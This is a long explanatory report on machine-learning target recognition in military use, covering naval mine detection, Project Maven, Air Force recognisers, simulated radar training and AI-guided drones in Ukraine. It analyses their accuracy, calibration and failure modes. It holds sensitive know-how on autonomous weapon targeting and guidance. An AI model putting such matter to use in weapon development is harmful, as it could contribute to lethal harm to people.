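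Photographs were also better for pretraining than radar or ultrasound images, even though those look more like sonar images. ResNet-50 reached 67.8 after pretraining on photographs, 65.7 after radar and 62.8 after ultrasound. Moore and colleagues suggest this is because the photograph collection is much larger and more varied.

The researchers never trained a network on images from the site used to test it, but they chose each network's settings by its average result on the same three test sites. A navy working at a fourth site could not choose settings this way, so it should expect a lower score. ResNeXt-152's lead is also less certain on the F1 score, which combines precision and detection probability at the best threshold. It scored 90.0, while Swin-Base scored 92.2. The small networks scored 70 to 71, so ResNeXt-152's advantage over them is large on either measure.

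Precision would also fall if targets were rarer. Suppose a network finds 90% of targets and 90% of its reports are correct when there are 30 pieces of clutter for every seven targets, as in the test. It then mistakes 2.3% of the clutter for targets. The researchers' validation set, used to check for overfitting, had 159 non-targets for each target. At the same false alarm rate, only about 20% of the network's reports on that set would be correct.

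These results seem to conflict with Williams's success with tiny networks. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. Gerg and Williams had images from eight exercises, while Moore and colleagues trained each network on images from only two places. A tiny network may be sufficient when the training images cover many seabeds, while a large one already trained on photographs may work better when they cover few. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The 2026 study also did not include a recogniser with hand-made features, so its 30-point gain is over another kind of trained model.

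### Retraining between missions

The US Navy needs recognisers that work in many seas. On a page by Latent AI, a software supplier to the Navy, DIU's Alex Campbell points out that the Red Sea floor does not look like the seabed near Hawaii. Updating a drone's recogniser used to take up to six months, and in that time the drone might use a model trained on different mines and a different seabed.

In autumn 2022, DIU hired five software companies to speed this up in Project AMMO (Automatic Target Recognition using Machine Learning Operations for Maritime Operations). According to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Applied Physics Laboratory make the recognition models. The five companies supply the tools to track, change and redeploy those models.

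Commander Eli Ford described how this worked in a naval exercise in autumn 2023. The drones collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated models through the AMMO system. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days.

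Later figures from Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, vary. Its *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* claims that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment to the drones from six months to six days. A summary of another of its case studies gives two weeks for each. The company may have counted different steps, but it is safer to expect an update to take one or two weeks than a day or two.

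The Navy has kept paying for the system. In April 2025, Axios reported that a new award would extend the work beyond mines (*Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*). A year later, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million (Stone, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, 2026). The software combines sonar and camera data, monitors how well the models perform in the field, and helps the Navy correct failures. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. The Navy has also ordered more Lionfish underwater drones, citing a growing need for mine detection (The Jerusalem Post, *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*).

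These orders show that the Navy values quick updates, but they don't show how many mines the updated models find. The 97% figure measures only time, and a model retrained in six days could still have a lower detection probability than the old one, so somebody has to retest it before the next mission.

Training a model also requires sonar images. Williams (2023), in *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data*, notes that collecting data under water can be slow and prohibitively expensive, and that navies want to keep using old data when they buy a new sonar. In a 2018 study that Valdenegro Toro describes, Williams took networks trained on images from one sonar and trained them further on images from another, which improved their results even with fewer examples of each object.

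For a new type of mine, a navy may have no sonar images at all. Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships and equipment, is developing a simulator that uses physics to generate realistic sonar data. An earlier experiment suggests that training on artificial images can make classifiers less accurate. Barngrover, Kastner and Belongie (2015), whose paper is also in Valdenegro Toro's review, cut objects out of real sonar images and pasted them onto other pieces of seabed. With one kind of hand-designed feature, classifiers trained on the pasted images were about 3 percentage points less accurate than those trained on real ones. With another kind, accuracy was about 90% after training on real images and 70% after training on pasted ones, though the best method of making the pasted images reduced the gap to 6 points.

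## US Army and Air Force trials of trained target recognition

A navy looking for mines on the seabed has time to survey, retrain its models and return. Analysts who look for tanks and missile launchers in satellite or drone images have less time, because the targets move and the search area may cover hundreds of square kilometres.

Nobody could write adequate rules for finding vehicles in overhead images. From above, a lorry can look like a shed, a tank may be half hidden by a tree, and the appearance of both changes with the sun, the season and the camera. A rule for detecting bright rectangles about seven metres long would also detect shipping containers. People recognise such objects fairly well, but there are far too few analysts. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst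 would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that speed, Maxar's customers would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses trained models to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and, later, in satellite images. Reports of its early accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book, adds that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, rocks as buildings.

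Both figures could be right. A model that finds 80 of 100 real vehicles and also reports 100 rocks and trees as vehicles has a detection probability of 80%, but only 44% of its reports are correct. "Accuracy" could mean either number, and much of the published evidence on Maven has this ambiguity.

### People and a model searching together

The best-known test figures come from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In October 2021 he described a recent test in which a model searched the images first and analysts then checked the places it had picked out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports these results:

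| | Precision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44% | not given |
| People alone | about 85% | more than 320 minutes |
| Model first, then people | over 95% | about an hour |

A model with more wrong reports than right ones can still be useful, because an analyst may need only seconds to see that a reported tank is a shed, while finding a tank takes much longer. O'Callaghan said an analyst no longer had to look through 700 square kilometres of imagery. If that was the area in the test, people working alone spent about 27 seconds on each square kilometre.

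The figures leave out missed targets because precision covers only reported objects, and an analyst who checks only the model's detections cannot find a vehicle it missed. O'Callaghan also did not give the number of objects or describe the terrain or weather. The 95% may not even be a precision figure, since he described it only as the team's ability "to identify what to look for".

To see how much this matters, imagine that the area held 200 vehicles. The following counts are invented, but they match the published precision figures:

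| | Vehicles found | False reports | Precision | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 120 | 153 | 44% | 60% |
| People alone | 150 | 26 | 85% | 75% |
| Model first, then people | 114 | 6 | 95% | 57% |

Here the analysts check 273 places in an hour, at about 13 seconds each. They make far fewer false reports than people working alone, but they find 36 fewer vehicles. If the model had found 180 of the 200 vehicles at the same precision, equally skilled analysts would have found 171, more than people working alone. The published results fit both cases, so they don't show whether the Army found more targets or fewer.

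The Army could have measured this with part of the time it saved. Searching a randomly chosen tenth of the area without the model would have taken about half an hour and given a rough count of what the model had missed. (The count would still be too low, because people miss vehicles too.)

The 2021 result was nevertheless a big improvement on the corps' first experiment a year earlier. In that trial, teams used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, say the first test "did not go especially well". By 2022, they report, 20 people were doing targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

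That comparison measures staffing and is weak evidence about recognition. The corps was using the Maven Smart System, a program that puts the models' detections on one map with many other kinds of data and helps staff assign weapons. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, estimated that people had previously spent 97% of their time assembling data. If he was even roughly right, a shared map could account for much of the saving without any recogniser.

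### Jungle, snow and damaged tanks

Maven's models did much worse in new surroundings. Their success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In Ukraine in early 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. The models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so a commander using them to assess damage might have attacked the same wreck twice.

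Allen had warned about this change of conditions in 2020. The drop was large enough to remove most of the model's value at the start of the war, when speed mattered most.

Retraining helped. The team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes attempts to do this overnight, but in the other interview she says the recovery took time. The team selected about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. A model trained mainly on tanks lined up on a road could learn to rely on the road to recognize tanks, but nobody has published a test of this.

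Kraus writes that by May 2022 the corps was regularly passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and The Kyiv Independent repeated, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Unless these figures came from older tests, they suggest that two years into the war, retraining had only partly fixed Maven's problem with snow.

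The comparison with soldiers also needs caution. Maven's developers struggled to say whether the models were better or worse than people because they had no human baseline, according to The Wire China. The published accounts don't describe how they measured any later baseline, or whether the soldiers and the model had the same pictures and the same amount of time.

The number of false detections per square kilometre is more useful for estimating workload. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. Over 700 square kilometres, that would be 7,000. At 13 seconds each, an analyst would need about 25 hours to reject them, nearly five times as long as people took to search the whole area alone in the Army test. A precision of 44% would also imply about 5,500 correct detections in the same area, which seems far too many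 for most battlefields. So either the imagery from Ukraine was much harder to analyse than the imagery in the Army's test, or the two figures are counts of different things.

### More users, but few accuracy figures

Use of Maven has since grown, and more than 100,000 people now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026). The US military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 5,000 a day afterwards. These models speed up the steps around detection, such as summarising data and comparing options, but don't find vehicles in images.

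None of these figures measures accuracy. The most specific recent evidence on recognition is about ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its developers have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

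Higher speed also affects the human check that produced the good result in 2021. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions rapidly: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the analysts in the invented example had checked only half of the model's reports and accepted the rest, the team's precision would have dropped from 95% to about 60%. The Army's 95% came from analysts who took the time to look, and it may not hold for a headquarters working at wartime speed.

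Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven was the cause, because the military could have carried out more strikes or chosen different targets. Kraus also writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. But the finding weighs against any claim that the early models made strikes safer.

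### The Air Force's confident mistakes

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test with a much worse result. An experimental recogniser had first worked with angled views of one surface-to-surface missile. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

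The viewing angle was probably a major cause, as it was in Shaya's tests with radar images. But the Air Force also changed the sensor and the number of missiles, and Simpson did not say how much each change contributed. He also did not give the number of images, so the 25% is only a rough figure.

Simpson was more worried about the recogniser's confidence. It was about 90% confident in its answers, so a user could not have told from its output that three quarters of them were wrong. An operator who sees 90% on a screen will probably trust it, much as Patriot crews trusted the missile symbol in 2003.

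### Why confidence can differ from accuracy

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The following invented example has 200 reports from a familiar view and 200 from a new one, with totals that match the Air Force's two percentages:

| Confidence | Reports in each view | Right in the familiar view | Right in the new view |
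|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 114 | 30 |
| 85% | 60 | 51 | 15 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Average: 90% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 50 (25%) |

In the familiar view, the confidence exactly matches the accuracy in every row. In the new view, it is 65 percentage points too high on average. If a cautious user accepted only reports with at least 90% confidence, 120 reports would remain in the new view, but only 30 of them, still 25%, would be right. Raising the threshold helps only if more confident reports are also more often correct.

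The truck-and-car classifier described earlier shows how this can happen. With the weights 3 and 0.5, a greenhouse 12 metres long and of average brightness gets a score z of 9, or 99.99% confidence that it is a truck. The training data contained no greenhouses, and the classifier cannot output "neither". Its confidence depends on how far the object lies on the truck side of the dividing line, and an object can lie far on that side without resembling any truck.

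Training can also make a model overconfident about ordinary trucks. If an optimiser doubles all the weights, every object stays on the same side of the line, so no answer changes. But a truck's score rises from 1.1 to 2.2, and the model's confidence rises from 75% to 90%. The loss for that truck falls from 0.29 to 0.11, so training favours larger weights as long as the model classifies the training examples correctly. A large network can get almost all of its training images right, so training may keep raising its confidence even though its error rate on new images stays the same.

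Engineers can correct some of this overconfidence after training. Using labelled images held out of training, they find a number that, when all the scores are divided by it, makes the confidence match the success rate. In the example above, dividing by 2 would bring the 90% back to 75%. This does not make the answers more accurate, and the correction is only reliable for conditions like those in the labelled images. If the Air Force had had enough labelled pictures from directly above, it could have trained the recogniser on them.

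Simpson said the result was "not the algorithm's fault" because the Air Force had supplied the wrong training data. The wrong data explains the low accuracy, but the lack of warning also depends on the network's design. A network can compare a new image with its training images and label it "unknown" if none is similar, much as Lincoln Laboratory's program did with its templates. An ordinary confidence score does not include this check.

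### Why pictures of enemy equipment are scarce

Developers of self-driving cars can respond to a failure by filming more pedestrians and streetlights, on any road, from any angle and in any weather. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that nobody can do the same with Chinese or Russian missile launchers. A military may have plenty of overhead images of such equipment but very few from other angles, because its satellites and drones normally look from above. The Air Force's recogniser, however, was apparently short of overhead images.

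Even data that a military has already collected may be unusable. When Maven began, its team had access to several years of drone video, but the recordings were stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems. Later, when the team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it learned that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission, a practice the Navy at first resisted changing.

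The images also need labels. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, labelling them would take someone who knows the equipment about a month. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. They were inconsistent, and some became so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies. The agency that runs part of Maven now has a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone.

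War worsens the shortage of training images because snow, camouflage and battle damage produce images that no peacetime collection contains. It also eases the shortage, because the enemy brings out its equipment where satellites can photograph it. The performance of Maven's models recovered in Ukraine because Russian tanks were there to photograph. A recogniser that has to work on the first day of a war can't rely on wartime images.

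### Training on simulated radar images

Simulation could fill some of these gaps. A program that computes how radar waves reflect from a three-dimensional model of a tank can produce a correctly labeled image from any angle. MSTAR, the collection of real radar images of ten vehicle types, is a convenient test of whether a network trained on simulated images also works on real ones.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, tried to imitate what a military would know about foreign vehicles. They simulated the radar accurately, since a military knows its own sensor. For each type of vehicle, they used one ready-made computer model found on the internet, without correcting its mistakes. The bulldozer model was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade raised, while the real one's was on the ground. Some tank turrets pointed the wrong way. They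 did not try to reproduce the real surroundings. Two ordinary computers took two weeks to produce images of each vehicle at every half degree of rotation and three depression angles.

The first results were poor. When Camus and colleagues applied a method from Inkawhich and colleagues to their own less perfect images, it got 20% right, while the best of the earlier methods got 27%. Inkawhich and colleagues had reached 91% by training on simulated images and testing on real ones, but their simulation used models of the same vehicles that were in the test, adjusted with notes and photographs from the day. Other researchers had also shifted the vehicles in the real images to line up exactly with the simulated ones.

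They then built up a better method step by step:

| Training on simulated images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 24% |
| With vehicles shifted at random | 43% |
| With random variations in the radar and background | 50% |
| With adversarial training | 67% |
| With a larger network | 73% |
| With the average of ten networks and of shifted copies of each test image | 75% |

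Domain randomisation randomly varies the resolution, noise and ground brightness of every training image and removes some of the vehicle's bright spots. If the variations are wide enough, real images may fall within their range. Adversarial training changes each image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network relies less on fine details that may be inaccurate in the simulation.

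The first two rows give the scores when the engineers had set the brightness of the simulated ground close to its real value. When the simulated ground was much too dark, the scores were 19% and 26%. Domain randomisation then improved the result by 25 points instead of 7, so it is most valuable when the enemy's location, and therefore the brightness of the ground, is not known in advance.

The network was 75% accurate overall, but it recognised 96% of the self-propelled howitzers and only 48% of the BRDM-2 scout cars. Camus and colleagues compared several versions of the network on the real test images, so the 75% figure may slightly overstate its accuracy on untested vehicles. Masarik and colleagues' template-based network had reached about 92% after training on other simulated images. Much of the difference could be due to how closely each simulation matched the real vehicles.

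Real training images have a similar weakness. Camus and colleagues trained an older network design on real images of one T-72 tank. It recognised 93% of other images of that tank but only 72% of images of T-72s with different equipment. The method trained only on simulated images recognised 77% of the T-72s. For the BMP-2 fighting vehicle, the scores on unfamiliar variants were 68% for real training images and 80% for simulated ones. The comparison favours simulation because its network was larger and used all the extra techniques. Still, the results suggest that a varied set of rough simulations can be about as useful for training as real images of a different variant of the vehicle.

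A developer who has only simulated images cannot tell whether a model will fail on real ones. The methods that scored 20% to 27% on real images all showed no sign of trouble during training, and Camus and colleagues note that such failures cannot be detected at that stage. Even a few hundred real images, kept for testing, would therefore be very useful.

### Telling warheads from decoys

Missile defence has the same difficulties in an extreme form. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a decoy can travel alongside a warhead on almost the same path. The defender has to decide within minutes, usually from far away, which object to hit. Real examples of an enemy's warheads and decoys in flight are very rare, and the enemy can change their designs. Simulation can supply the missing images only if the defender knows roughly what the objects look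 like and how they move.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software to combine radar, satellite and other data on space and missile threats, saying that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should also attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts may go to analysts or directly into automated systems.

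This request is evidence of a need, but it doesn't show that trained models can meet that need. Peck's account of the request mentions neither warheads nor decoys, and separating two objects that are close together is only the first step in identifying the dangerous one. Northrop Grumman has announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian to bring AI into missile defence, and BAE has one with Scale AI. Peck gives no detection probabilities or error rates for any of these projects. Much of the relevant test data is surely secret, so the lack of public results doesn't prove that the models fail.

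Calibration would matter a great deal here because interceptors are scarce. Suppose a recogniser is 90% confident that it has found the one warhead among nine decoys, and that interceptors never miss. If the 90% figure is right, a single interceptor stops the attack nine times out of ten. If the recogniser is as overconfident as the Air Force's was, one interceptor stops it only a quarter of the time, and the defender might do better to fire at all ten objects.

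Flight tests can't easily settle which of these is true. Even 20 correct choices in 20 tests would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, and the tests would have to use decoys that the defender had built or guessed at.

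## Drones that recognise and follow a target

A small attack drone may have to finish its flight with nobody able to correct it, whereas an analyst can reject a wrong detection from Maven before anyone fires. Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into the target by live video. The video and steering commands travel by radio, and both armies have learned to break that link.

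### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

A jammer transmits noise that drowns out the drone's radio signals. The two armies at first used jammers to protect only their most valuable equipment, but jammers later became common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Jamming is strongest near the jammer, so a drone approaching a target with a jammer beside it tends to lose its radio link during the final approach, when steering matters most.

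Kateryna Bondar describes other weaknesses of the link in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Signals can also arrive two to three seconds late. In that time, a lorry at 40 kilometres per hour covers 22 to 33 metres.

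A program on board the drone can follow a target using the current camera picture, without a link to the pilot. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where Ukrainian soldiers suspected a Russian drone team was operating. Jammers stopped the first two drones, which were ordinary models. On the third attempt, a different pilot marked the building from high above and handed control to the program. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), another pilot recalls a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a tank and says they could not have hit it without the additional guidance.

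Another solution, which needs no AI, is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long optical cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both armies turned to such drones in 2024 and early 2025 because they were having trouble with onboard vision.

Onboard guidance has spread since then. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it made that year. By the end of 2025, one manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules, although drones under full human control were still far more common. In August 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use, according to УНН's *Более 70 систем с искусственным интеллектом помогают Силам обороны поражать цели* (2026).

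### Three functions that reports merge

The phrase "AI drone" can refer to any of three functions:

| Function | What the program has to work out | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Following a marked target | Where the thing that the pilot marked is in the next picture | Mostly hand-written matching, prediction and steering, sometimes with a neural network added |
| Recognising a class of object | Whether the picture contains a tank, a lorry or a person | A trained model |
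| Choosing a target | Which of several objects to attack | A person, or a hand-written order of priority applied to the trained model's labels |

Manufacturers rarely publish their code, so the last column describes common engineering practice and may not fit every product.

To follow a target, the program can store the part of the picture that the pilot marked and look for the best match in the next picture, much as DSMAC searched its map. A filter predicts where the object should appear, and a steering rule keeps the drone pointed at it. Engineers can write all of this by hand. The code contains no information about what a tank is, so the program would follow a haystack in the same way if the pilot marked one.

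The program has to update the stored piece during the approach, because a vehicle looks ten times as wide from 100 metres as from a kilometre. But if it keeps replacing the piece with the latest match, small errors add up. Suppose the vehicle is 40 pixels wide and every match is half a pixel too far left. After 40 pictures, or little more than a second of video, half of the stored piece shows road instead of vehicle. A neural network that finds the object's outline can reduce this drift. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system that works this way, with one algorithm for tracking, another for flying and a separate network for the target's boundaries.

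Recognition depends much more on training than following does, and the range at which it works is disputed. CSIS reports that the range grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The cameras may explain the difference. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers a 100-degree view, a 7-metre tank at 500 metres spans about five pixels, which is too few for reliable recognition.

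A weapon can choose its target without a trained model. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, and the sensor-fuzed shells described earlier attack whatever meets their criteria. A drone with a trained recogniser may choose its target using a short, hand-written priority list, such as air-defence systems first, then tanks, then lorries.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Some weapons make the final choice of target within narrow limits that people have set beforehand. Others continue the attack alone only if they lose contact with the operator. If the operator had already marked the target before the link failed, a person still made the choice, although nobody can reverse it afterwards.

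Drones that choose their own targets seem to have been rare so far. In June 2026, Toggweiler reported in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones two years earlier. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), the manufacturer that supplied the technology said this was a test and that it never put the technology into wider use. In October 2026, military officials still said that people made the decisions about lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, 2026).

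### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which are estimates rather than trial results. The interviewees have experience with the drones, and some also sell them.

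The figures cover the final approach, after a pilot has confirmed the target. They are therefore evidence of how well the drone follows a target, which engineers can largely program by hand, and not of how well a trained model recognises tanks.

The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap drones, but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. A rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled operators. CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", although its two ranges would allow anything from 3.5 to 8.

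CSIS adds that an attack may now take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This estimate follows almost directly from the hit rates, so it doesn't separately confirm them. At a success rate of 12%, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average, compared with 1.3 at 75%.

According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official gave Reuters different baseline hit rates in July 2024: 30 to 50 percent for most units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots. The official also predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80 percent. CSIS later reported 70 to 80 percent as the rate achieved in practice. The forecast may have been accurate, but people may also have repeated a figure they had already heard.

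Ryan Tseng, president of the American manufacturer Shield AI, similarly says that munitions using the company's software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026)). The figure is the company's own, and its meaning depends on which launches the company counts.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 drones crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. The pilots mark a target with the other 60, and 45 of those hit. The hit rate is 75% of the attacks in which the guidance took over, but 45% of all launches. Comparing the 75% with a figure for ordinary drones that counts every launch would make the improvement look much larger than it is. Early losses are a real problem. The manufacturer who spoke in May 2025 said that Ukrainian units struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision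 within range of a target.

The definition of a hit is also generous. Drone operators told CSIS that they expect the guidance to reach a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the explosion does serious damage.

Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This and the higher hit rates can both be true, because jamming can break a pilot's link. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80% of the time with a working link and never without one, while the guidance hits 65% of the time whether or not the link works. If jamming breaks the link in 60% of attacks, the pilot hits 32% of the time overall, about half as often as the guidance. If jamming breaks it in only 10%, the pilot hits 72% of the time, slightly more often than the guidance.

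The gain is probably real where jamming is heavy, since a mediocre tracker is better than no control at all, but its size is uncertain. A unit could measure it by randomly assigning aided and unaided drones to its next hundred attacks and counting every launch.

### Lost locks and poor visibility

Early experience was discouraging. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Its makers had advertised that it could identify targets autonomously, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, called the claim unverified. The following month, an independent analysis suggested that Russian operators had switched off the AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense. The publication also found no measurable effect from either side's AI drones after more than four months at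 the front.

Nobody outside the Lancet's development team can say why it selected the debris. The cause could be drift of the kind described above, or a few frames in which smoke or dust hid the vehicle. A matching program always finds a best match, even when the target is out of view. Engineers can require a minimum score, as DSMAC's did, but DSMAC could continue on its inertial estimate when no match scored high enough. A drone without a link to its operator has to give up the attack if it rejects its best match, so a strict threshold prevents some attacks on wrong objects but wastes some drones.

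Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras much less useful, and dense city streets confuse both the programs and trained operators. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. It worked better on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

These problems may not appear in a demonstration. A New York Times reporter watched a NORDA drone pursue a car across fields for half an hour, and the driver could not escape it. But it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and no trees or power lines stood in the way. Following a car that passes behind a row of parked vehicles is much harder, because the program may switch to a different vehicle.

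### What field data and updates changed

Drone developers in Ukraine have a constant supply of new pictures of enemy equipment, which the US Air Force lacked for its missile recogniser. Even so, they had the same problem with changed conditions. In 2022 a group of volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, few vehicles drove past those cameras. The team had to analyse drone footage instead, which showed vehicles at other angles, sizes and resolutions, and the old models became much less useful.

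The team responded by writing common labelling rules and building one large collection of images. A separate test set includes vehicles in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train their own models on a selection of images that matches their drone's camera and altitude. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single general one. Each small model has a narrower range of conditions to handle, but somebody has to make sure that each drone carries the right model.

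Recognition systems can be updated quickly with new data. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. They then update all the stations remotely.

The first version of NORDA's tracking software could take control of a drone 400 metres from the target and worked only on stationary objects. By the fifth version, in summer 2025, it could take control from 2,000 metres and follow moving vehicles. Pilots who can hand over control earlier lose fewer drones to jamming near the target, so the longer distance probably matters more for the hit rate than a small gain in recognition. But these are the company's figures, and a longer distance also gives the tracker more time to drift.

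The size of a training set is a poor measure of its usefulness unless its variety is also known. The manufacturer of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises a model that was trained on more than 800,000 frames and can lock onto fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is only about nine hours of film at cinema speed and question whether it is enough. It could be enough if the frames show many vehicles in many places, but nine hours of the same few vehicles on one test range would be less useful than a few thousand well-chosen pictures.

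### A recogniser inside written limits

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The recognition software came from the Swedish company Scaleout and the drone from BAE Systems. The press reported the trial in September, and Downing (2026) wrote in the headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that the drones "require no human input".

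People had made several decisions before the flight. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), people also defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. The software detected, ranked and selected the target within the limits people had set.

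Limits of this kind are hand-written rules around a trained model. A designer might let the drone attack only if it is inside the mapped area, the time is within a set period, the object is labelled as a permitted type, and the recogniser's confidence exceeds a threshold. An engineer can read each rule and test it separately, unlike the recogniser's weights.

The rules about place and time can come close to a guarantee because they don't depend on the recogniser, but they rely on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and that estimate may be 100 metres off, the planner has to draw the boundary at least 100 metres inside the area where an attack would be acceptable.

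The list of permitted types is much weaker. It checks only the recogniser's label, so a tractor labelled as a tank will pass. A confidence threshold doesn't reliably stop this, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong label, as the US Air Force's missile recogniser did.

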